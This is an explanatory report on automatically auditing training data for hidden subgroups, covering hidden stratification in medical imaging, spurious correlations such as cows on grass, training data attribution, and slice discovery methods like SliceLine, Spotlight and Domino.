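# Automated auditing of training data for hidden subgroups that cause unwanted model behavior

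## What hidden subgroups are and how they affect a trained model

A hidden subgroup is a set of examples in a dataset that share an attribute not marked by any label or other record. For example, medical images all labeled "lung cancer" can include both solid and subsolid tumours, some at the center of the lung and others at its edge (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019, *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*). A model trained on such data can do badly on one of the unmarked groups, or learn an unwanted behavior from one, while every score its developers look at stays high. Automated auditing of training data tries to find these groups with software, often another AI model, because the datasets are far too large for people to read.

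### How models learn from examples

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "cow" and "no cow". Developers build it by training a neural network on examples labeled with the right answer, rather than by writing rules. The network consists of layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections of adjustable strength. When it answers wrongly, the training algorithm adjusts those strengths slightly to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the typical result for images, in which the first layers may detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. Training tends to keep whatever features lower the error on the training examples, and developers choose none of them by hand.

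The network represents each input as a long list of numbers called an embedding. Similar inputs get similar embeddings, which can be treated as points in a space and compared by distance. The embeddings of two cow photographs, for example, are usually closer together than those of a cow photograph and a bus photograph. Many automated searches start from embeddings because a group that nobody labelled may still form a cluster.

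A language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, first learns to produce text by predicting the next word in huge amounts of writing. This stage is called pre-training, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that none of the writing is labeled true or false. The resulting model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers turn it into a better one through post-training. They give it example answers to imitate, then preference data, which are pairs of answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. Often they also use rewards, which are scores for the model's own attempts, to make high-scoring behavior more frequent. Fine-tuning is the general term for training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, whether to make it polite or good at reading X-rays.

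Most subgroups stay unlabelled because training datasets are too large for people to read through. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of language models whose training data anyone can download, which is rare. Pre-training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), whose experiments follow the Olmo team's post-training recipe, reports that this later stage uses 2.1 million example answers and 150,000 preference pairs, drawn from separate datasets for chat, mathematics, instruction following and other subjects. One person working full time would need almost three years to skim the example answers alone, at ten seconds each.

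### Subgroups and average scores

A subgroup, also called a slice, is any set of examples that share an attribute (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, *Domino*, 2022). Some subgroups are easy to find because the data records the attribute, as when a spreadsheet has a column for nationality or a photograph has a time stamp. A subgroup is hidden when no such field exists and the attribute is hard to compute from the raw input. For example, photographs taken at night form a hidden subgroup if the collection has no time stamps. In medicine, according to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), clinically important failures do not always correspond to the records developers have.

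A model's average accuracy can be high even when its accuracy on one such group is low. Suppose a model answers 950 of a test's 1,000 cases with 98% accuracy and the other 50 with 60% accuracy. It gets 931 plus 30 cases right, for an average of 96.1%. A developer who sees only that average has no reason to suspect that the model gets 40% of the small group wrong. Even if it got all 50 of those cases wrong, the average would still be 93.1%.

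Similar arithmetic applies during training, because the standard objective is also an average over all examples. Raising the small group's accuracy from 60% to 98% would add 1.9 points to overall accuracy, the same as raising the large group's from 98% to 100%. Optimizing the average therefore does not particularly favor improving the small group.

A failing subgroup is one on which the model does clearly worse than on the rest of the data. Eyuboglu and colleagues require average performance inside the group to be lower than average performance outside it by more than a margin, ε, which depends on the application. In their experiments with trained models, they measured accuracy and set the margin at 10 points. The group of 50 above falls short by 38 points.

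This definition needs a limit on what counts as a group. Without one, anyone can collect a model's wrong answers after the fact and call them a subgroup with zero accuracy, so a search for the worst group has no useful answer. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) note in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* that this makes the problem unsolvable in theory, but that it becomes tractable because the groups people care about have some structure. The usual requirement is coherence, the degree to which the members of a group share one attribute that a person can name. Photographs taken at night form a coherent group, while the 39 cases a model got wrong may well have no such attribute in common.

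### Spurious correlations

A model can fail on a group simply because the group is small, but often it fails because of a cue it learned from the rest of the training data. A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and the right answer that holds in the training data but should not be relied on. In images, the cue is typically a background, a texture or a secondary object. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the mechanism using a label *y* and an attribute *a* that usually accompanies it. If *a* is easier to learn than whatever really distinguishes *y*, a model trained to minimize average error will rely on *a*, because the objective does not distinguish between the two. The model then makes errors on examples where *a* appears with a different label.

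In statistics, "spurious" normally means "not causal", which is too broad for this purpose. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of the tide, whose phase correlates with how bright the night is because both follow the moon. Neither affects the other, but the correlation is stable, and someone could reasonably use it to make predictions. Calling a correlation spurious in the sense used here is therefore a judgment about where the model will work and what its users would accept.

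The standard example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial image tagger on pictures of cows. The tagger labelled a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For two pictures of cows at the seaside, its top five labels included "beach" and "water" but not "cow". A few pictures are weak evidence, so the paper also reports a controlled test with photographs from automatic wildlife cameras at 20 sites in the American Southwest. A classifier trained on photographs from some of the sites misclassified 19% of new animal photographs from those sites and 41% of photographs from other sites in the region, where the species were largely the same but the backgrounds differed.

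Larger and more general models still rely on spurious correlations. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) examined mistakes by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that handles both images and text, and identified 124 distinct types of spurious correlation behind them. The best of the 15 models tested answered 37.1% of the resulting questions correctly. Because the questions came from known errors, this figure doesn't estimate how common such mistakes are in ordinary use, but it does show that several models share them. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (August 2026) still described vision-language models as liable to follow the background when the object is missing or ambiguous.

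### Failing subgroups and responsible subgroups

A model can fail on one group because of a different group in its training data. In an invented version of the cow case, the training set has 5,000 photographs of cows, 4,950 on grass and 50 in barns, and another 5,000 photographs without cows, hardly any of which contain grass. Grass is then almost as good a sign of "cow" as the cow itself and is much easier to detect, so the model learns to rely on grass.

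Once in use, the model misses cows on beaches. Those pictures are a failing subgroup, and an auditor finds them by looking at errors. But the training set contains no cows on beaches, so searching it for similar pictures would not reveal the cause. The cause is the 4,950 photographs of cows on grass. A list of errors would not lead an auditor to them, because each has a correct label and the model handles nearly all of them correctly. They are a responsible subgroup, meaning a subgroup of training data whose removal or change would alter the behavior in question. The same photographs would also lead the model to detect cows in empty meadows, so one responsible subgroup can cause two failing ones.

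To identify a hidden subgroup that causes unwanted behavior, an auditor has to ask what the model would have done had the data been different. In *GUDA*, a method for image generators, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) ask how the model would behave if a whole group had been absent from training. The direct way to answer is to remove the group, retrain from scratch and compare the two models. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes the same comparison for any subset of the data and for tasks from image classification to next-word prediction. Methods that estimate such effects, usually without retraining, are called training data attribution.

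A subgroup's influence has to be measured for the whole group. Removing one cow-on-grass photograph from the invented set changes almost nothing, because the model learns the same association from the other 4,949. Adding up 4,950 effects of roughly zero would therefore suggest that the photographs are harmless. Murata and colleagues give this redundancy as one reason why scores for individual examples do not sum to the influence of a group.

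A group's effect also depends on how the data is changed, and two changes to the same group can have opposite effects. Deleting all 4,950 photographs leaves only the 50 cows in barns, and a model trained on those may not recognise cows anywhere. Keeping them all but editing half so that the cows stand on sand, snow or tarmac would force the model to rely on the animal itself. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out more generally in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that the influence of training data is undefined until someone specifies the behavior to measure, the change to the data and how the altered model is trained. In their experiments, changing any one of these could alter the ranking of examples by influence, even when they calculated the effects exactly.

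Jain and colleagues trained a classifier to sort photographs of faces into "young" and "old", using a training set in which old men and young women outnumbered young men and old women by four to one. Its accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 56.7%. They then estimated whether each training photograph helped or hurt accuracy on the groups with poor results. The most harmful photographs were in the large groups and shared recognisable traits, such as "young" faces with gray hair or "old" faces with bushy eyebrows. Many had wrong labels, such as platinum blond hair recorded as gray. Removing five such subgroups and retraining raised accuracy on the worst group to 68.4%. Removing photographs by their individual estimates instead raised it to 75.6%, so the five subgroups accounted for much of the harm but not all of it.

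### From harmful data to an audit

A subgroup can harm a model in several ways. It may contain too few examples for the model to learn from, as with patients who have a rare disease. Its labels may be wrong more often than those of other examples, so the model learns the mistakes. It may contain a misleading cue, as when a model for detecting collapsed lungs relied on the chest drains that doctors insert to treat them. Or it may teach a behavior that the model then shows in other contexts. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that rewards for one playful style of answer led the company's chatbots to mention goblins in other styles too.

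Language models add a complication because post-training mixes many datasets, each built to teach something different. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, give the example of a programming dataset whose prompts happen to use unusually formal vocabulary. A model trained on it may learn to treat formal language as a request for code, even if every answer in the dataset is correct.

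A useful audit has to find the hidden subgroup, describe it, and show that it matters. Finding it produces a list of examples. A description, such as "cows on grass", lets people recognise further members, collect more of them, and decide whether the model should use the cue. To show that the model fails on a subgroup, it is enough to collect new examples that fit the description and measure how much worse the model does on them. To show that a subgroup is responsible for a behavior, someone has to change the data, retrain the model, and check whether the behavior changes.

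That last test is too expensive to repeat for every suspicious group. Ettinger and colleagues report that the largest Olmo 3 model took about 56 days from the start of training to its evaluation, on a cluster of 1,024 specialised processors that would cost about $2.75 million to rent for that period. Post-training took only about nine of those days, so an auditor who suspects the post-training data can test a few groups by repeating that stage alone, but has to rely on estimates for the rest.

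## Hidden stratification: what average scores conceal

In 2019 Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used the term "hidden stratification" for hidden subgroups within a labelled class. A model can score well on the class as a whole while failing on one of these subgroups. They were especially concerned about medical images. Serious diseases tend to be rarer than mild ones, so the small group on which a model fails may be the patients whom errors would harm most.

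### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

Their clearest example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors commonly treat by inserting a drain, a tube that is clearly visible on an X-ray. The researchers examined an existing network trained on CXR-14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The team then labelled the test images for drains and scored the network separately on those with and without them.

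They measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. For pneumothorax, the network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

About 80% of the pneumothorax (collapsed lung) cases in the test set had chest drains, so the overall figure mostly describes patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. A hospital would want a model to catch the untreated cases, which can be fatal. Even at a threshold low enough to wrongly flag half of the X-rays without pneumothorax, the network missed 15% of the cases without drains, compared with 1% of those with drains.

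The gap suggests that the network had learned to detect chest tubes, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge that harder images may account for part of it, since untreated collapsed lungs are often small and radiologists miss them too. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, came closer to separating the two explanations by testing eight large pre-trained image models on small collapsed lungs only. They first kept each model fixed and trained a simple classifier on its embeddings. One model detected 96.7% of the cases with a chest tube, but none of the eight did better than guessing on the cases without one. Fine-tuning the whole of that model raised its figure for cases without a tube to 72.0%. The models were poor at outlining the collapsed area with or without a tube, which suggests that the cases with tubes were not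 simply easier to see.

The gap isn't always this large. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier built on a model trained on medical images and reports. They measured AUCs of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. However, for X-rays without pneumothorax, they used drain labels assigned by another program, and they found that some images labeled "no drain" contained one. These errors may have blurred the difference.

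### Imbalance, shift and unfairness

Hidden stratification differs from class imbalance, in which one label has far fewer examples than another. Counting labels reveals class imbalance but not hidden subgroups, and a model's performance can vary widely between subgroups even when they are equally large. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues showed this with CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small photographs in 20 broad classes, each with five equally common subclasses. They trained a network on the broad classes and used the subclass labels only to score it. The worst subclass could score more than 30 points below its class as a whole. When they randomly shuffled the subclass labels within each class, the variance between subclasses dropped by 66% on average, so chance explains only a minor part of the differences.

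Distribution shift is another problem separate from hidden stratification. Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*, define it as a difference between the data a model learns from and the data it encounters once deployed. The pneumothorax network failed on test images from the same collection as its training images, so its weakness did not depend on a new hospital or scanner. The two problems interact, and the survey treats hidden stratification as a source of one kind of shift, in which the mix of subgroups changes. In an emergency department where most collapsed lungs are still untreated, the network's performance would probably be much nearer 0.77 than 0.87.

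A model can pass checks for unfairness between known demographic groups and still fail a hidden subgroup. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six models trained on X-rays and text. Performance varied with age, but differences by sex and race were mostly small. Five of the models were worse at detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays without chest drains than in those with them, and the sixth did little better than guessing on most diseases.

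A hidden subgroup sometimes explains a performance gap between demographic groups. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that men and women had chest drains at different rates in two X-ray datasets, which seemed to explain most of the difference between the sexes in pneumothorax detection. In *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) clustered skin and breast images by appearance and found that the clusters matched sex, age and skin type only weakly. Yet with five of the six fairness methods they compared, models trained to perform evenly across these clusters had smaller gaps between demographic groups than models trained using the demographic labels.

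### Four causes of failure

According to Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, a model may do badly on a subgroup because the subgroup is rare, its labels are poor, its distinguishing features are subtle, or the model relies on a misleading cue that the subgroup lacks.

They tested the effects of rarity and poor labels by changing the training data. Removing 75% of the dolphin photographs from CIFAR-100 lowered accuracy on dolphins from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 69% to 65%. Giving a quarter of the mountain photographs random wrong labels lowered accuracy on mountains from 90% to 73%, while accuracy on the broad class that includes mountains fell from 87% to 82%.

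The evidence on subtle features comes from comparing existing groups, where several causes can affect performance at once. A network for detecting hip fractures, trained on X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, had an AUC of 0.994. Its sensitivity, the share of true fractures it caught, was 0.981 overall but 0.911 for cervical fractures (those through the neck of the thigh bone) and 0.900 for fractures that a radiologist judged subtle. It therefore missed both kinds about five times as often as fractures in general. Cervical fractures made up 13% of the 643 cases. Only 38 cases were subtle, so the 0.900 figure reflects about four missed fractures.

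MURA, a collection of limb X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", shows that small groups don't always do worst. A network trained on it reached an AUC of 0.91 overall. Its AUC was 0.98 for metal implants, which made up 11% of the abnormal cases, but only 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, the largest group at 43%. A radiologist's review found that the original labels marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal, compared with 92% of the fractures. Worn joints are also much harder to see than metal, and the comparison doesn't show how much each factor contributed. The researchers doubt that this failure would hurt patients, since degenerative disease is rarely unexpected or urgent.

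Models can also miss subtle findings in breast X-rays. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* (2025) found that models were more likely to miss architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, even after accounting for breast density, race and age.

The remedy depends on the cause. If a subgroup is rare or badly labelled, developers can collect more examples of it or correct its labels. If the model relies on a misleading cue, as with the cows on grass, its errors on one subgroup come from a different subgroup in the training data. In the pneumothorax case, that is probably the treated patients, whose labels may all be correct. The 2019 study did not retrain the network without these patients to check whether they caused the errors.

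### Three ways of looking

The hip and MURA results came from what Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call schema completion, in which experts decide in advance which subgroups matter and label the test data accordingly. This gives exact scores, but only for the subgroups the experts thought to list. Labelling every possible subgroup takes too long, and a new treatment or disease can make the list obsolete.

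Error auditing, in which an expert looks for patterns in the model's mistakes, revealed the drain problem. Nobody has to guess the subgroups beforehand, but the expert has to recognise the pattern by eye. A rare subgroup is especially easy to miss, even if its error rate is very high, because it may contribute only a handful of mistakes.

The remaining option is to let an algorithm propose the groups. The search then depends less on what one person notices, although someone still has to interpret the output. The main weakness of this approach is that the algorithm can separate only groups that differ in the features it analyses.

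### The clustering test

To find out how much an algorithm could do, the researchers checked whether a simple one would rediscover subgroups they already knew about. They used k-means, a standard clustering method, in four steps:

1. Take all test images of one class, such as those labelled "pneumothorax", and record the embedding from which the network computes its final answer for each.
2. Choose a number of clusters, *k*. The algorithm places *k* centres among the embeddings, assigns each image to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats until the clusters settle. Do this for *k* = 2, 3, 4 and 5.
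3. For each *k*, consider only clusters with more than 100 images and keep the two whose error rates differ most.
4. From the resulting pairs, return the one whose centres are farthest apart.

A person can then compare the high-error cluster with the low-error cluster. The table gives each known subgroup's share of each cluster and of the whole class.

| Class and subgroup | High-error cluster | Low-error cluster | Whole class |
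|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax: chest drains | 17% | 84% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 carnivores: bears | 36% | 6% | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 outdoor scenes: forests | 36% | 8% | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 household objects: lamps | 28% | 12% | 20% |
| MURA abnormal: metal implants | 29% | 26% | 11% |
| MURA abnormal: degenerative disease | 12% | 8% | 43% |

On the chest X-rays, a radiologist comparing the two clusters would have had a good chance of noticing the drains. On MURA, the two clusters were nearly identical in both respects. Degenerative disease made up 43% of the class but little of either cluster, which suggests most of those cases were in clusters the procedure discarded.

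The results probably differ because the networks had learned to represent different things. If a network uses drains to detect pneumothorax, its embeddings must distinguish images with drains from images without them, and k-means can detect that difference. The MURA network was trained only to separate normal from abnormal images, which did not require it to distinguish kinds of abnormality. Limb X-rays also differ in more obvious ways, such as which joint they show, and the clusters may have reflected those differences instead.

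The researchers called the procedure a first attempt and doubted whether its clusters would be useful in practice. They also knew which subgroups to look for, so they could easily recognise success. Later algorithms use more sophisticated search methods. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) applied a version of one such algorithm, Domino, to a model for detecting enlarged hearts, using a dataset of 223,228 chest X-rays. The model's accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the 15 groups the algorithm found, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups based on recorded attributes such as sex, age and X-ray view. In one group, associated with heavy men, the model detected only 10% of the enlarged hearts.

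Part of that wider range comes from the method, which groups images partly by the model's predictions. In the worst group, the model had called almost every image positive, so false alarms were bound to be concentrated there. Some of the other groups had no clear explanation in the dataset's unusually detailed records. The second-worst group was easier to interpret because many of its X-rays showed pacemakers. Retraining the model to do better on that group raised its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on images with and without the disease) on pacemaker cases from 70.0% to 73.2%, although only 200 test images had pacemaker labels.

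### CAPRA: searching when records are missing

In July 2026, *Beyond Metadata* introduced CAPRA, a method meant for hospitals whose images arrive without the usual records of the patient, the camera or the image quality. CAPRA starts with named groups, whereas clusters can be named only after someone works out what their members share.

Developers first list the attributes they want to check. For each attribute, a model estimates the missing value from the image alone, for example the patient's age band. CAPRA then adjusts these estimates using a small set of images with intact records, so that values given a probability of 70% are correct about 70% of the time. It fits and checks the adjustment on different patients, so that repeat images of the same person don't inflate its measured accuracy. Finally, it weights each attribute by multiplying how trustworthy the estimates are by how much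 the audited model's performance varies with that attribute. An attribute gets little weight if the images barely reveal it or if it makes no difference to the model's errors.

The tests covered retinal photographs, skin lesions and chest X-rays. For the retinal photographs, the largest gap in balanced accuracy was 18.2 points, between age bands. For the skin lesions, it was 50.3 points, between parts of the body. On the retinal photographs, most of the benefit of adding records came from the first 5%.

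CAPRA's groups also agreed with the recorded attribute most closely tied to failure for 83.3% of the retinal photographs, against 37.6% for clusters based on the images alone. CAPRA had an advantage in that comparison because it had learned the attributes from labelled examples. On the chest X-rays, its agreement was slightly lower than that of the clusters, at 70.5% against 72.2%.

The researchers then used CAPRA's groups with five existing methods for improving a model's performance on its weakest group. Accuracy on that group rose in 14 of the 15 combinations of method and dataset, though the best result on skin lesions was only 49.4%, up from 39.1%. The exception was the strongest method on chest X-rays, where accuracy on the weakest group fell from 77.7% to 74.5% and balanced accuracy fell from 89.5% to 81.0%. The only evidence from outside the original datasets comes from one collection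 of retinal photographs taken with handheld cameras, and the researchers say that CAPRA needs testing at more hospitals.

CAPRA also has the main weakness of schema completion, because it can fill in missing values only for attributes that someone thought to list. The list for the chest X-rays contained only sex, age band, view (frontal or lateral), and the direction of the X-ray beam, so it left out chest drains.

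## Algorithms that search for subgroups where a classifier fails

A slice discovery method takes a trained classifier and a set of labelled examples, and returns groups of examples on which the classifier seems to fail. The user doesn't have to specify which groups to check. Depending on the method, a group may be a combination of recorded attributes, a region of a model's embedding space, or a condition stated in words. The way a method defines groups limits which failures it can find.

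### The formal problem

Eyuboglu and colleagues define the problem with two inputs, a trained classifier *h* and a dataset of *n* examples, each with an input *x* and its correct label *y*. The dataset is usually a validation set, which developers keep out of training, because a network may classify nearly all of its training examples correctly. The output is a set of functions, ψ₁ to ψₖ. Each function takes an example with its label and returns 1 if the example belongs to its subgroup and 0 if it doesn't, so an auditor can also use it to sort new examples.

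The definition assumes that the data contains some coherent subgroups that are failing in the sense given earlier. For a subgroup *S*, a measure of performance ℓ, such as accuracy, and a margin ε, the condition is:

E[ℓ(h(x), y) | S = 1] < E[ℓ(h(x), y) | S = 0] − ε

E stands for the average, and S = 1 marks the members of the subgroup.

The search succeeds if, for every such subgroup, at least one of the returned functions satisfies:

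P(S = 1 | ψ = 1) > β

With β set to 0.8, more than 80% of the examples the function picks must belong to *S*. The condition doesn't require the function to cover much of *S*, so a function that picks ten cows on beaches and nothing else satisfies it, even if the data contains hundreds more.

In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) define the problem in nearly the same way but ask for a ranked list of image sets. The ranking matters because a person has to look through the results.

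An auditor with a real model doesn't know *S*, so they can't check either condition directly. Each algorithm instead optimises a quantity it can calculate from the examples and the classifier's outputs.

### Searching combinations of attributes

Tables are the easiest case because each column is already a named attribute. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) introduced Slice Finder, a program for tabular data. A subgroup is a list of conditions joined by "and", such as "country = Germany and gender = male". Slice Finder first divides numeric columns into ranges, such as ages 20 to 29.

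In one example, a model predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its loss is a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. The average loss was 0.35 for all 30,000 people, 0.41 for men, 0.22 for women and 0.56 for the 400 people with doctorates.

A candidate subgroup has to pass two checks. The first is effect size, which is the difference in average loss between the subgroup and everyone else, divided by the typical spread of the losses. It was 0.28 for men and 0.33 for people with doctorates, and the user chooses the minimum. The second is Welch's *t*-test, which estimates whether chance could explain a difference of that size. The search then works as follows:

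1. Calculate the effect size of every group defined by one condition, such as "sex = male".
2. Take the groups above the minimum effect size, largest first, and test each for statistical significance.
3. Report the groups that pass. Add one more condition to each group that failed either check, skipping any combination that lies wholly inside a group already reported.
4. Repeat with the longer combinations until the program has found the requested number of groups or has none left to try.

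Testing many groups produces false alarms. If each of eight independent tests has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 34%. Slice Finder therefore applies α-investing, which starts with a fixed budget of false-alarm risk, uses some of it on each test and adds to it after each statistically significant result.

The skipping rule keeps the reported groups simple, but it can hide serious failures. If the minimum effect size is 0.25, "sex = male" passes, and the program never examines men with doctorates, however badly the model does on them. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, make this criticism and replace the two checks with one score:

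score = α · (ē_S / ē − 1) − (1 − α) · (n / |S| − 1)

Here ē_S is the average error in the subgroup, ē is the average error overall, and |S| is the number of examples in the subgroup. The first bracket raises the score for a high error rate, and the second lowers it for small size. The user sets α, between 0 and 1, to control how much the error matters. The dataset as a whole always scores zero, and only subgroups that score above zero count.

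The value of α can decide whether SliceLine reports a failing subgroup. In the invented test from the start of this report, a model got 40% of a group of 50 wrong and 2% of the other 950. The group's error rate is 10.3 times the average, and the dataset is 20 times the size of the group. With α at 0.5, the score is 0.5 × 9.3 − 0.5 × 19, or about −4.9, so SliceLine leaves the group out. With α at 0.9, the score is about 6.4.

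Unlike Slice Finder, SliceLine is guaranteed to return the highest-scoring subgroups. It can do this without checking every combination of conditions because adding a condition never increases a subgroup's size or total error. SliceLine uses the sizes and errors of broader subgroups to calculate the highest score that any narrower one could reach. It skips the narrower subgroups if that score is zero or less, or no higher than the lowest score on its current list of top subgroups. It also skips subgroups below a minimum size, by default 32 examples or 1% of the data, whichever is larger.

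Both programs need the classifier's error on each example and a table of attributes, but no access to the classifier's internals. They can't find a subgroup defined by an attribute that isn't in the table. Researchers can apply them to images by adding columns of metadata about each image. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) applies SliceLine to such metadata, with subgroups such as men who are more than 90% hidden from view.

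### Clusters and spotlights among embeddings

George, the method that Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) introduced in *No Subclass Left Behind*, needs no such columns. It relies on the fact that a classifier computes its answer from its final embedding alone. If the embeddings of cows on beaches had the same distribution as those of cows on grass, the classifier would be equally accurate on both. So if it is less accurate on cows on beaches, the two distributions must differ, and a larger gap in accuracy requires a larger difference between them.

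George trains a classifier in the usual way, takes the embedding of every example, compresses it to a few numbers and clusters each class separately. It chooses the number of clusters with the Silhouette score, which compares how close examples are to their own cluster and to the nearest other one. Standard clustering often missed small groups, so George makes too many clusters and then filters out spurious ones. It then trains a new classifier to do as well as possible on the worst cluster. Across four image tasks, this cut the error rate on the worst true subclass by an average of 22%, compared with 51% when training used the true subclass labels.

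The argument implies that the embeddings contain some information about any subgroup where the classifier fails, but not that the subgroup forms a cluster. On the limb X-rays in the previous section, for example, k-means failed to separate metal implants from worn joints, although the network did far better on the implants. George also can't find a subgroup that spans several classes, because it divides one class at a time.

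d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, stopped dividing up the data and searched directly for a region with high loss. Their algorithm gives each example a weight that depends on its embedding *x*ᵢ:

kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0)

The weight is 1 at the spotlight's centre, μ, and falls to 0 at a distance set by τ. The algorithm adjusts μ and τ to maximise the weighted average loss while keeping the total weight above a minimum. Without that minimum, the spotlight could shrink to the single worst example. The minimum was 2% of the dataset for images and 5% for other data. The spotlight starts by covering the whole dataset and narrows over 5,000 small steps. To find another region, the algorithm reduces the loss it counts for examples the spotlight has already covered, then repeats the search.

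For a classifier that predicted gender from face photos, five spotlights picked out side views, young children, shadowed or obscured faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The algorithm had no labels for age or race. George's clusters for the same model mixed camera angles, lighting and obstructions.

Another test used a model trained to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews in English. The first spotlight highlighted reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently classified as negative. A list of the individual reviews with the highest loss would have been much less useful, since almost all of them had star ratings that contradicted their text. Searching for a region instead of individual errors helped to avoid this noise. However, the researchers judged what each group had in common by looking at the examples or their most distinctive words. They also describe their results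 on chest X-rays and question answering as more ambiguous.

Spotlight needs an embedding and a loss for every example. In the original paper, both came from the model under audit. Spotlight can't isolate a subgroup smaller than its minimum size, or capture one whose members lie in several distant parts of the embedding space. The loss also doesn't distinguish between types of error, so a missed cow and a false detection of one can have the same loss.

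### Domino: combining similarity with errors

Domino keeps those errors apart by using the labels and the classifier's answers themselves. It takes its embeddings from a separate model, such as CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and text to place a picture close to words that describe it. Domino then looks for the set of groups that makes the data most probable. The quantity it maximises is the log-likelihood:

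Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)ᵞ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)ᵞ

The outer sum runs over the examples and the inner sum over the candidate groups. Each factor has its own job:

- P(Sⱼ) is the share of the dataset that belongs to group *j*.
- P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) measures how well the example's embedding, *z*ᵢ, fits the group. Each group has a centre and a spread, and the value falls with distance from the centre. This factor draws similar examples together.
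- P(yᵢ | Sⱼ) is how common the example's correct label is in the group.
- P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ) is how common the classifier's answer, ŷᵢ, is in the group. Together with the label factor, it draws together examples with the same kind of error, such as cows that the classifier called "no cow".

Domino fits the groups by expectation-maximisation. It starts with groups in which almost all examples have the same label and the same answer from the classifier. It then estimates the probability that each example belongs to each group, recalculates the groups' centres, spreads and proportions from those probabilities, and repeats these two steps.

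Some of the resulting groups contain mostly correct answers, so Eyuboglu and colleagues fit 25 groups and keep those in which the mix of answers differs most from the mix of labels. This selection can miss a group in which every answer is wrong. If half of the group are missed cows and half are false alarms, the answers and the labels are both 50% "cow" and 50% "no cow". Domino can report such a subgroup only by splitting it into one part for each kind of error.

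The exponent γ sets how much labels and the classifier's answers count compared with similarity. Suppose a dataset consists of four photographs, all labelled "cow", and each photograph's embedding is a single number. The two taken on a pasture have embeddings 0 and 1, and the two taken on a beach have embeddings 4 and 5. The classifier recognises the cows at 0 and 4 and misses those at 1 and 5.

Domino could group the photographs by place, into {0, 1} and {4, 5}, or by answer, into {0, 4} and {1, 5}. Each place group has a standard deviation of 0.5, and each answer group has a standard deviation of 2. Every photograph is exactly one standard deviation from its group's centre in both cases, so its embedding factor is about 0.484 in a place group and 0.121 in an answer group. The answer factor is 0.5 in the place groups, since each has one hit and one miss, and 1 in the answer groups. The label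 factor is always 1, and each group holds half the data.

If each photograph belongs entirely to one group, its product of factors is:

| γ | Grouped by place | Grouped by answer | Preferred grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.242 | 0.060 | Place |
| 1 | 0.121 | 0.060 | Place |
| 2 | 0.060 | 0.060 | Tie |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.060 | Answer |
| 10 | 0.0002 | 0.060 | Answer |

Neither extreme helps much here. Grouping by place produces coherent groups, but the classifier gets half of each right, so its error rate is the same in both. Grouping by answer isolates the two cows the classifier missed, but they have nothing else in common. Domino actually assigns memberships as probabilities, so the switch between the two groupings would not fall at exactly 2.

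Eyuboglu and colleagues used γ = 10. This is less extreme than it looks here, because real embeddings have many coordinates, up to 128 after Domino compresses them, and each contributes a multiplier to the embedding factor. The researchers advise lowering γ when the groups seem incoherent and raising it when the classifier does not perform poorly on them.

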